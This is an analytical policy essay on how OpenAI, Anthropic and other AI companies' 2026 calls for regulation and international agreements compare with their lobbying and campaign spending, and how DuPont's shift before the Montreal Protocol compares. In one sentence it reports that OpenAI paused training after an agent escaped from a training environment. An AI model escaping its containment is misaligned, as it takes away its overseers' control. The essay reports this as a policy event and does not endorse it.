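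Altman and Amodei told the Council that increasingly autonomous systems could outpace institutions, concentrate power and escape human oversight. They asked for human control, shared testing standards and measures against misuse, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). These requests match step three, technical standards without legal force. The American government refused even these if they meant global rules. Trump said the United States "rejects" global rules, and his science adviser told the Council the same, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

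Washington did agree to a smaller measure with China. Around Xi's visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit training runs or allow inspections, so it falls well short of a binding agreement on frontier development. It resembles the incident reporting that OpenAI had proposed on 21 September. But OpenAI made that proposal after the talks with China, so it may simply have known what the two governments could agree on.

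The US government responded to the companies' request for legislation with voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

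Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The government had therefore taken up the part of his plan that companies could carry out without a new law. OpenAI had told Congress twenty days earlier that voluntary commitments were not enough. The companies went further than the White House on national law, which counts against the idea that they were only adapting to official plans. But their requests for international rules included little that Washington had ruled out.

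### The essays of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would pace frontier development more generally. His legal proposal in June had covered the release of dangerous models. Speed limits would also restrict how companies develop models, which is closer to what a treaty on frontier AI would have to control.

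Anthropic began to apply some of this to itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that it also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

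The international part of Amodei's plan hardly changed. He now described it as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although in June his company had wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. That view is easier to reconcile with one country limiting the speed of AI development than with an international power to halt training.

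The same day, OpenAI published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

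As a common measure OpenAI suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. In its usual form,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words in the test, or pieces of words, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that gave each correct word a probability of one in ten would score 10, and a lower score is better. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ".

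The choice of measure affects how an agreement could be verified. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an authority could track computing power and energy use, which inspectors can partly observe from outside a company. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a test text it was not trained on. An agreement based on perplexity would therefore depend on something like Amodei's embedded evaluators, and would also need a rule for turning a text-prediction score into a limit "relative to people".

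Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI did say that the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called the proposal a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits. This is a little harsh, since a company that promised to stop at a threshold would be giving something up, but nobody can hold a company to a threshold it has not specified.

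### Where the requests fall on the position scale

| Statement | Request at home | Request abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, February | Regulation, "urgently" | Something like the IAEA: step five, no date |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | None specified | Organisation able to slow development, no inspectors: below step five |
| Amodei, June | Government power to block releases: step four | Coalition with compatible standards: step three |
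| Altman, July | None specified | US-led standards forum: step three |
| Hassabis, July | Binding US rules: step four | US-led watchdog: step depends on its powers |
| OpenAI, September | Mandatory rules before Congress adjourned: step four | Standards that each government may adopt or ignore: step three |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators required by law: step four | An attempt at coordination with China: no clear step |
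| Amodei, November | Law that includes speed limits: step four | Coordination with China, export controls kept: no clear step |
| Altman and Brockman, November | None specified | Limits that developers agree among themselves: step two |

On domestic regulation, Amodei stayed at step four all year, but the law he wanted expanded from testing before release to limits on development. OpenAI reached step four in September and attached a deadline. Its international proposals weakened over the year, from a tentative request for an inspectorate to one for standards, and then to one for an agreement among companies.

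A count of statements mentioning international cooperation would have shown a strong signal in September, but the signal is much weaker when the statements are scored by what the companies asked for. Only Altman's February statement is on step five, and it repeated an old proposal. The September requests did not include an international body with power over any company. A forecaster should raise the odds of an American law more than the odds of a treaty, although the American government had accepted neither by early December.

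### The critics and the companies' replies

Some critics question the companies' motives. Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules, or the body that enforces them, to serve the firms being regulated. The companies reply that the rules they propose would bind only themselves. Lehane wanted the federal requirements to apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and to exempt startups and small developers. He argued that public rules would reduce the power of companies that now largely regulate themselves.

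The exemption addresses the criticism that the rules would crush small competitors. It does not address the concern that pacing itself could protect whichever company is ahead when the limits begin. Amodei described keeping developers' "commercial advantage" as a benefit of coordinated pacing. The self-regulatory body is easier to criticize as regulatory capture than a federal law would be, because the largest companies would design the body that oversees them.

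The timing of Anthropic's June report has also raised suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that the report appeared days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially for an initial public offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Warning that its product may soon improve itself also advertises the product, but investors paying such a price expect fast growth, which a call to slow down threatens. The planned offering gave Anthropic a reason to want attention, but it does not explain why the company asked for restraint.

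Both companies published new proposals on 30 November, after the midterm elections, and Amodei's was more detailed than before. This suggests that the elections were not the main motive for the September requests, which came about eight weeks before the vote. A company might want to look responsible at that time, or to settle the law with the outgoing Congress, but requests made mainly for those reasons should have faded after the vote.

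A more direct objection is that the companies could slow down whenever they liked. Landymore thought that Altman's fears about the pace of AI read like a satirical newspaper headline, since he runs one of the biggest AI developers. OpenAI was also still releasing stronger models, and Lehane used Astra's capabilities to argue for urgency. The companies answer that a developer that slows down alone falls behind. OpenAI says it slowed down anyway in September, "at a real competitive cost", when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Anthropic's six-week delay is similar evidence, but it is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

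Other critics accept that the companies are sincere but doubt that the plan can work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the June proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race cannot slow down. Anthropic itself had said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Its request for tighter export controls makes it harder to get Chinese laboratories to agree. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so he would rather keep the controls even if that makes a deal less likely.

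## Lobbying and campaign money compared with public statements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-wrote the 2023 essay that proposed an international inspectorate and the November 2026 essay that proposed limits on superintelligence. He and his wife are also among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Based on the essays alone, Brockman would count as a supporter of strict international rules.

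Most lobbying and campaign money goes towards national or state law, so it bears on a treaty only indirectly. But no company has yet had to decide whether to accept international inspectors, so the closest available test of the companies' requests for stricter rules is how several of them responded to a modest California law.

### What the records contain

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, which bodies they contacted and who did the lobbying, but they do not have to say which side they took. The forms therefore do not show that Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia have opposite aims when they lobby on chip exports to China.

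The forms also leave out many conversations. American law generally counts someone as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for a client, so executives can often call officials without registering. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Executives can also gain access through appointments. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both sit on the White House's AI advisory council.

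Organisations in the EU's transparency register give a broad estimate of their yearly lobbying costs and list the laws that interest them. The register also links to records of meetings with senior European Commission officials. It contains little information on what a company argued or on its lobbying of national governments, which also negotiate EU laws.

Responses to government consultations and letters about bills are more useful for the position scale because they state a position, often with proposed wording. But a company can stay polite in its own letter while a trade association sends a hostile one.

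Super PACs disclose their donors and what they spend on each candidate, but money can reach them through organizations that do not disclose its source. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by the Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

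### Federal lobbying since 2023

The companies reported these amounts, in millions of dollars:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 13.1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 14.5 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | Under 1 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.2–0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

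Published lobbying totals for the largest companies differ by a few million dollars. Alphabet spent $16.6 million in 2025 according to Issue One figures reported by Raw Story, but *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the total at $13.1 million. Alphabet files through more than one subsidiary, which explains much of the gap.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). POGO, a government watchdog, counts more spending than Issue One does. The 22% increase implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4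 million. POGO's growth rate is therefore more useful than its total for comparison with the table.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending rose every year, whether they were asking for an inspectorate, warning about China or calling for a slower pace. A rising total is therefore weak evidence of which rules a company wants. It partly reflects how much government decisions affect the company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). OpenAI also faced government delays in releasing its latest model. Any company in that position would hire lobbyists, whatever it thought about a treaty.

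The lobbying topics are more informative than the totals. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement and health care. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Meta's topics included child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy. Axios mentioned no international agreement among any company's topics, although OpenAI published its plan for an international coordinating organisation in the same quarter. The omission means that the plan was not visibly taking up much of OpenAI's lobbyists' time, but it does not prove that OpenAI was insincere, because lobbyists follow bills and Congress had no treaty to consider.

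Nvidia's spending has the clearest connection to a treaty, because most serious proposals depend on governments knowing where advanced chips are. Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* links heavy spending by technology companies to friendlier federal policy, including the reversal of the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. CBS News put the cost of Nvidia's campaign for those sales at about $10 million. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that this figure only partly matched the filings, which name the chip bills involved. Anthropic wanted tighter controls but did not prevent the reversal, though its spending was also rising quickly.

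### OpenAI and the European AI Act

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while Altman was calling for global regulation. Through freedom of information requests, TIME had obtained a paper in which OpenAI argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves, although customers might put them to high-risk uses. The high-risk category carried the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. The version the European Parliament approved that month gave developers of general-purpose systems lighter duties, much as OpenAI had wanted.

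OpenAI sent the paper in September 2022, eight months before the essay that proposed an inspectorate. The company might have changed its mind in between, which weakens the charge of double-dealing. Altman's remarks are harder to excuse. In May 2023, days after the essay appeared, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, and then said that it had no plans to leave.

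The paper and the essay are also compatible in substance, because GPT-3 would have fallen well below the essay's threshold for inspection. OpenAI could consistently want heavy rules for future systems and light ones for the products it was selling. That position is also convenient, because the heavy rules would cost the company nothing until later.

A second European test came in July 2025, when the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and the safety and security of the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying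 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Of the measures in this record, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an international rule backed by a regulator, and most of the leading American developers signed it. Signing committed them to little extra, since the AI Act would bind them either way, so it is only weak evidence that they would accept inspectors. Meta's refusal to sign is stronger evidence that it would not.

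### Three state bills

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down. The bill was milder than the licensing Altman had supported in the Senate a year earlier, but OpenAI opposed it. In a letter, OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because differing state laws would slow innovation and many of the risks concerned national security. Google and Meta also sent objections.

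Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047 that would limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and remove a proposed state agency. Legislators made several of the changes, and Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic arguably weakened the bill before accepting it, but it gave its qualified support when a veto was still possible and its main competitors wanted one.

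SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less of developers. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, saying it preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the EU code.

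Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill. He said the company had used its legal battle with Musk as a pretext for pursuing critics, including Encode (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support while asking for a federal law. Leading the Future then spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the act, when he ran for Congress. Calvin told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". Brockman donated as an individual, but Goldman reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is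 considered a force behind the network.

### Federal preemption

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the measure. Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, saying it would remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

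The moratorium is a good test of companies that say they want one national standard instead of fifty state ones, because it included no national standard. A company that wanted one had reason to insist on it before accepting a moratorium. OpenAI's March 2025 request, which paired relief from state laws with voluntary cooperation, was similar to the moratorium.

Leading the Future also wants national rules that override state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the spending as an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them.

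### Campaign money in 2026

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million of this money on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the rest was unspent or went to state races or groups that do other political work.

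Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the second network. Amodei gave the network another $1 million of his own. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. But Earle also reported that Public First Action passed $3 million to a super PAC supporting Bores. Both reports can be right if the $3 million came from other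 donors. Even then, Anthropic's gift could pay for the nonprofit's other work and free those donors' money for campaigning.

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Stan's later figures for Bores are slightly higher, with over $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress but did not get an opponent of regulation in his place.

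The networks then mostly avoided close contests, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

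Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost, but this is weak evidence about the networks themselves because Democrats won both houses by wide margins. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, which is a better sign of public opinion. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the large technology companies and has an interest in a high count, but generous counting alone is unlikely to explain so large an increase.

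Meta concentrated on the states, allocating $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI through committees such as the American Technology Excellence Project and a separate one for California. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that Google also spent heavily in California, on races that could affect future state rules on AI and data centres. State officials don't vote on treaties, but if companies succeed in blocking state laws, they lose one reason to want a national law, and OpenAI has argued that national rules must come before international ones.

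Public opinion turned against the industry before OpenAI changed its requests. Bores's primary was in June, and anger about data centres grew over the summer. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules in September, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. This sequence fits the response claim. But the swarm incident happened and AI research sped up in the same months, so the dates alone are not enough to establish which of these developments led OpenAI to change its requests.

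### Research on the companies' influence

Kevin Wei and three co-authors published the most direct study of how AI companies might capture regulators, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, in 2024. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who described several channels of influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic researchers, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

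If the experts are right, a speech about an inspectorate may itself be lobbying, because an official who spends a year discussing a distant international body has less time for a bill that could pass now. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar criticism of OpenAI's April 2026 paper on economic policy, writing on X that it worked as "cover for regulatory nihilism" because its large ideas would not come about without political work that OpenAI was not doing.

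The study can suggest where to look for influence, but it cannot show how often this happens. It relies on what 17 experts have noticed, and because they already work on AI policy, they may share the same suspicions. The interviews also took place before the large campaign spending of 2026.

*Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, used House lobbying disclosures to count everyone who lobbied on AI at least once in a year. The number rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, or from 11% to 26% of all federal lobbyists. Because one mention was enough, the count includes hospital and bank lobbyists with a passing interest in AI. Bloomberg Government estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025. Neither figure separates lobbying for regulation from lobbying against it.

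Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", though Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception. Critics of Anthropic say that its support for regulation serves its own interests. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) argues that big companies have no need to capture rules that they wrote themselves. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the New York Post that regulation benefits a company "because it hinders your competitors". Hindering competitors may well be part of Anthropic's motive, but the state laws it supported, like the federal rules that OpenAI requested, fall hardest on large developers.

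### One rule or none

Companies accused of hypocrisy usually answer that they oppose local rules because they want one strong rule instead of many weaker ones. This is reasonable, since fifty state laws could impose conflicting duties and a state cannot negotiate with China. But a company that means it should be able to name the higher-level rule it wants, ask for one at least as demanding as the local rule, and accept the local rule until the higher-level one takes effect.

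OpenAI failed this test in 2025 and came much closer to passing it in 2026. Its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024 could have been sincere, since Altman had asked for federal licensing a year earlier. By March 2025, however, it was asking for relief from state laws without proposing a binding federal rule to replace them. In September 2026 it asked for a mandatory federal law and accepted state laws in the meantime. The money given to Leading the Future still conflicts with that request, because the network wants light national rules.

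**Anthropic** fits the defence best. It has repeatedly said it prefers federal law, yet it supported SB 53, opposed the moratorium and paid for a campaign for stronger rules. Its record on SB 1047 is more mixed. Its behaviour on national law is also weaker evidence about a treaty than it may seem, because the company has lobbied harder for export controls than for any agreement with China.

**Google** accepted the EU code, which covers many countries at once, and has asked for federal law to override state laws. Both positions fit a preference for uniform rules, but its reported support for the moratorium does not, because that measure contained no federal standard. Hassabis called for binding American rules in July 2026, but Google was still spending on California races in October.

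Microsoft asked for licences for powerful models in 2023, and its lobbyists reportedly supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws two years later. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the company expected Congress to pass a federal law soon. Microsoft signed the EU's AI code of practice, and its lobbying budget has stayed near $10 million a year, so there is no sign of a large campaign against regulation.

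Meta cannot claim to oppose only state rules, since it also rejected the EU code. But its spending is largely consistent with its public statements, and it never asked for licences or an inspectorate. If Meta called for binding international rules, that would be stronger evidence for a forecaster than the same call from a company whose statements change often, because Meta would be giving up a position it has spent tens of millions of dollars defending.

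In public, Nvidia has mainly asked for freedom to sell chips, and it has lobbied for the same thing. Because it designs most of the chips that a treaty would have to track, its opposition could matter more than the support of a company that trains models. Amodei and Altman can offer to open their own laboratories to evaluators, but they cannot provide a record of where Nvidia's chips have gone.

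## The ozone agreements and DuPont's change of position

In the 1980s, governments asked DuPont to accept international limits on what it sold, which no government has yet asked of a frontier AI developer. DuPont fought the regulation of CFCs for twelve years before accepting a mild global limit in September 1986. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, and in March 1988 the company promised to stop making the chemicals altogether. Industry support therefore came before the treaty, but when DuPont accepted the limit, governments had already been negotiating for three years and the United States was close to regulating on its own.

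### A conditional promise, 1974–1978

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

DuPont had more at stake than any other producer. It owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with the help of DuPont officials. In 1975 the company promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It also asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research, and warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.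 The promise committed DuPont to very little, because the company would decide which research was credible.

Johnson Wax announced in 1975, before regulators required it, that it would stop using CFCs in spray cans. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses. According to *Chlorofluorocarbon phaseout begins*, manufacturers had to stop making the banned sprays by 15 December 1978 and stop shipping them between states four months later.

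Most European governments did not adopt a similar ban. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market because of the US ban. After that, American companies had good reason to fear national rules that did not apply to their foreign competitors.

### The lobby against regulation, 1979–1985

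In 1979 DuPont reported that substitutes for CFCs were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much and take ten years to develop. Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, says the company wanted its audience to conclude that the task was nearly hopeless (Grist, *No, ozone regulations were not easy*, 2011).

In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending CFC controls beyond aerosols, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont had promised to act on credible research, but it did not treat this forecast as credible. It helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and industrial users, to resist the EPA.

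The threat of regulation soon passed because the Reagan administration had little interest in new environmental rules and the Academy's next reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to between 2% and 4%. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. DuPont and the other producers now dropped the research because customers would not pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal.

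The United States took part in international negotiations from 1983, according to declassified State Department papers released with Benedick (1987), *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, a memo by the chief American negotiator. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring. They could not agree on controls, so they planned a series of workshops and hoped to adopt a protocol in 1987.

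That spring British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in the early southern spring had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this loss, and scientists disagreed for two more years about whether CFCs were the cause. Maxwell and Briscoe think the word "hole" did more than the data to attract the press and the public.

### Industry accepts a limit, September 1986

By 1986 DuPont was under pressure for several reasons. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and the settlement required the agency to decide whether CFCs needed further regulation. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. World CFC production had also returned to its level before the aerosol ban.

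In June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the effects of this growth. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and recommended holding production at existing levels. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

The Alliance changed its position on 16 September. According to the campaign paper *Du Pont*, it had argued earlier that year that the science was too uncertain to justify any action. Now it asked the US government to work with other countries on a "reasonable global limit on the future rate of growth" of CFC production capacity. Read literally, this would have let output go on rising. (Parson dates the announcement to August, but a State Department memo written two months later quotes the text and gives the September date.)

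DuPont waited until the Alliance had announced its position before announcing its own. In a statement sent with a letter of 26 September, DuPont supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention "to limit world-wide CFC emissions". It still saw no immediate hazard at current levels, but argued that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It also wrote that, if governments or the market supplied the incentive, substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, compared with the ten years it had estimated in 1979.

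On the position scale, DuPont moved from step one, no new rules, to between steps four and five. It now wanted binding international limits but did not mention inspection. The international process was already well under way. Delegates had finished a UN workshop on CFC controls in Leesburg, Virginia, on 12 September, four days before the Alliance's announcement, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986).

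### Montreal, 1987

Negotiations on the protocol opened on 1 December 1986. The American government asked for a freeze followed by cuts that would end all but a few uses, which was far more than American industry had offered. By April 1987 the chairman had drafted a compromise with a freeze, a 20% cut and a further 30% cut.

Some American officials, mainly at the Interior Department and the White House science office, then tried to weaken their own government's position. Secretary of State George Shultz defended it in a letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese on 1 June. He cited American industry as evidence of a growing consensus, since it now officially advocated "at least a global freeze". The Senate voted 80 to 2 that month for a prompt cut of at least 50%, and Reagan eventually sided with the negotiators. Shultz could not have cited industry's support a year earlier, and his use of it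 is the best evidence that company support helped to cause the treaty as well as preceding it.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries would freeze their consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% by mid-1994 and cut it by another 30% by mid-1999. Developing countries had ten extra years, and the Soviet Union could finish plants already under construction. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council estimated the real reduction at 35%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The United States had wanted a 95% reduction.

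A DuPont spokeswoman told the newspaper that the cuts were unnecessary because CFCs posed "no imminent hazard", and that substitutes were still five to seven years away.

Accounts differ on how far American industry supported the treaty. Parson says the companies that had accepted a freeze "screamed bloody murder" at cuts of 50% and felt punished for their good deed. Benedick, who led the American delegation, told the Senate years later that American companies had stayed out of the campaign to undermine the treaty and had endorsed Reagan's position (Benedick 2005, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). Both accounts could be right, since a company can object to deep cuts without trying to wreck the talks. But the spokeswoman's remarks on the day of signing are closer to Parson's account.

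### Refusal and phase-out, 1988–1990

In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, as it had promised in 1975. According to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, the company's chairman refused in early March, and the Senate approved the Protocol unanimously that same month.

On 15 March a panel of scientists convened by NASA announced that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. The models behind the Protocol had predicted that no such loss would occur for decades. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. As soon as it published its findings, he and Steed recommended that DuPont phase out production entirely. On 24 March, about three weeks after its chairman's refusal, the company announced that it would do so.

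The promise went well beyond the treaty, which was not yet in force. By August only the United States, Mexico and several smaller countries had ratified it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

Governments caught up in June 1990, when they met in London and agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. They also set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The European Community had wanted to end production by 1997, but DuPont doubted that this was possible, and the American government held out for 2000. In 1992 governments brought the date forward to 1996.

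### The European producers

European companies resisted longer. Benedick told the Senate that the European Community had based its position largely on the claims of ICI, Atochem and the German company Hoechst. Executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

In January 1987 the European producers accepted a limit on world output, provided it left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, but France signed anyway. A forecaster watching only Atochem would not have predicted the agreement, while one watching DuPont would have expected a much weaker treaty than the one governments signed.

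Germany later pushed the Community towards a full phase-out. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut, Hoechst accepted an eventual end to production. It earned only about 0.5% of its turnover from CFCs. The Community agreed in March 1989 to end production by 2000. Falkner credits Hoechst with helping to bring about this change, and its December statement did come before the Community's decision. But Hoechst announced its own deadline of 1995 in April, a month after that decision.

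### The lead times

| Change of position | Agreement that followed | Lead time | What governments had already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's conditional promise, 1975 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 12 years | No international talks on controls |
| The Alliance and DuPont accept a global limit, September 1986 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 12 months | Negotiated since 1983; adopted the Vienna Convention 18 months earlier |
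| DuPont promises a phase-out, March 1988 | London amendments, June 1990 | 27 months | Signed the Protocol 6 months earlier |
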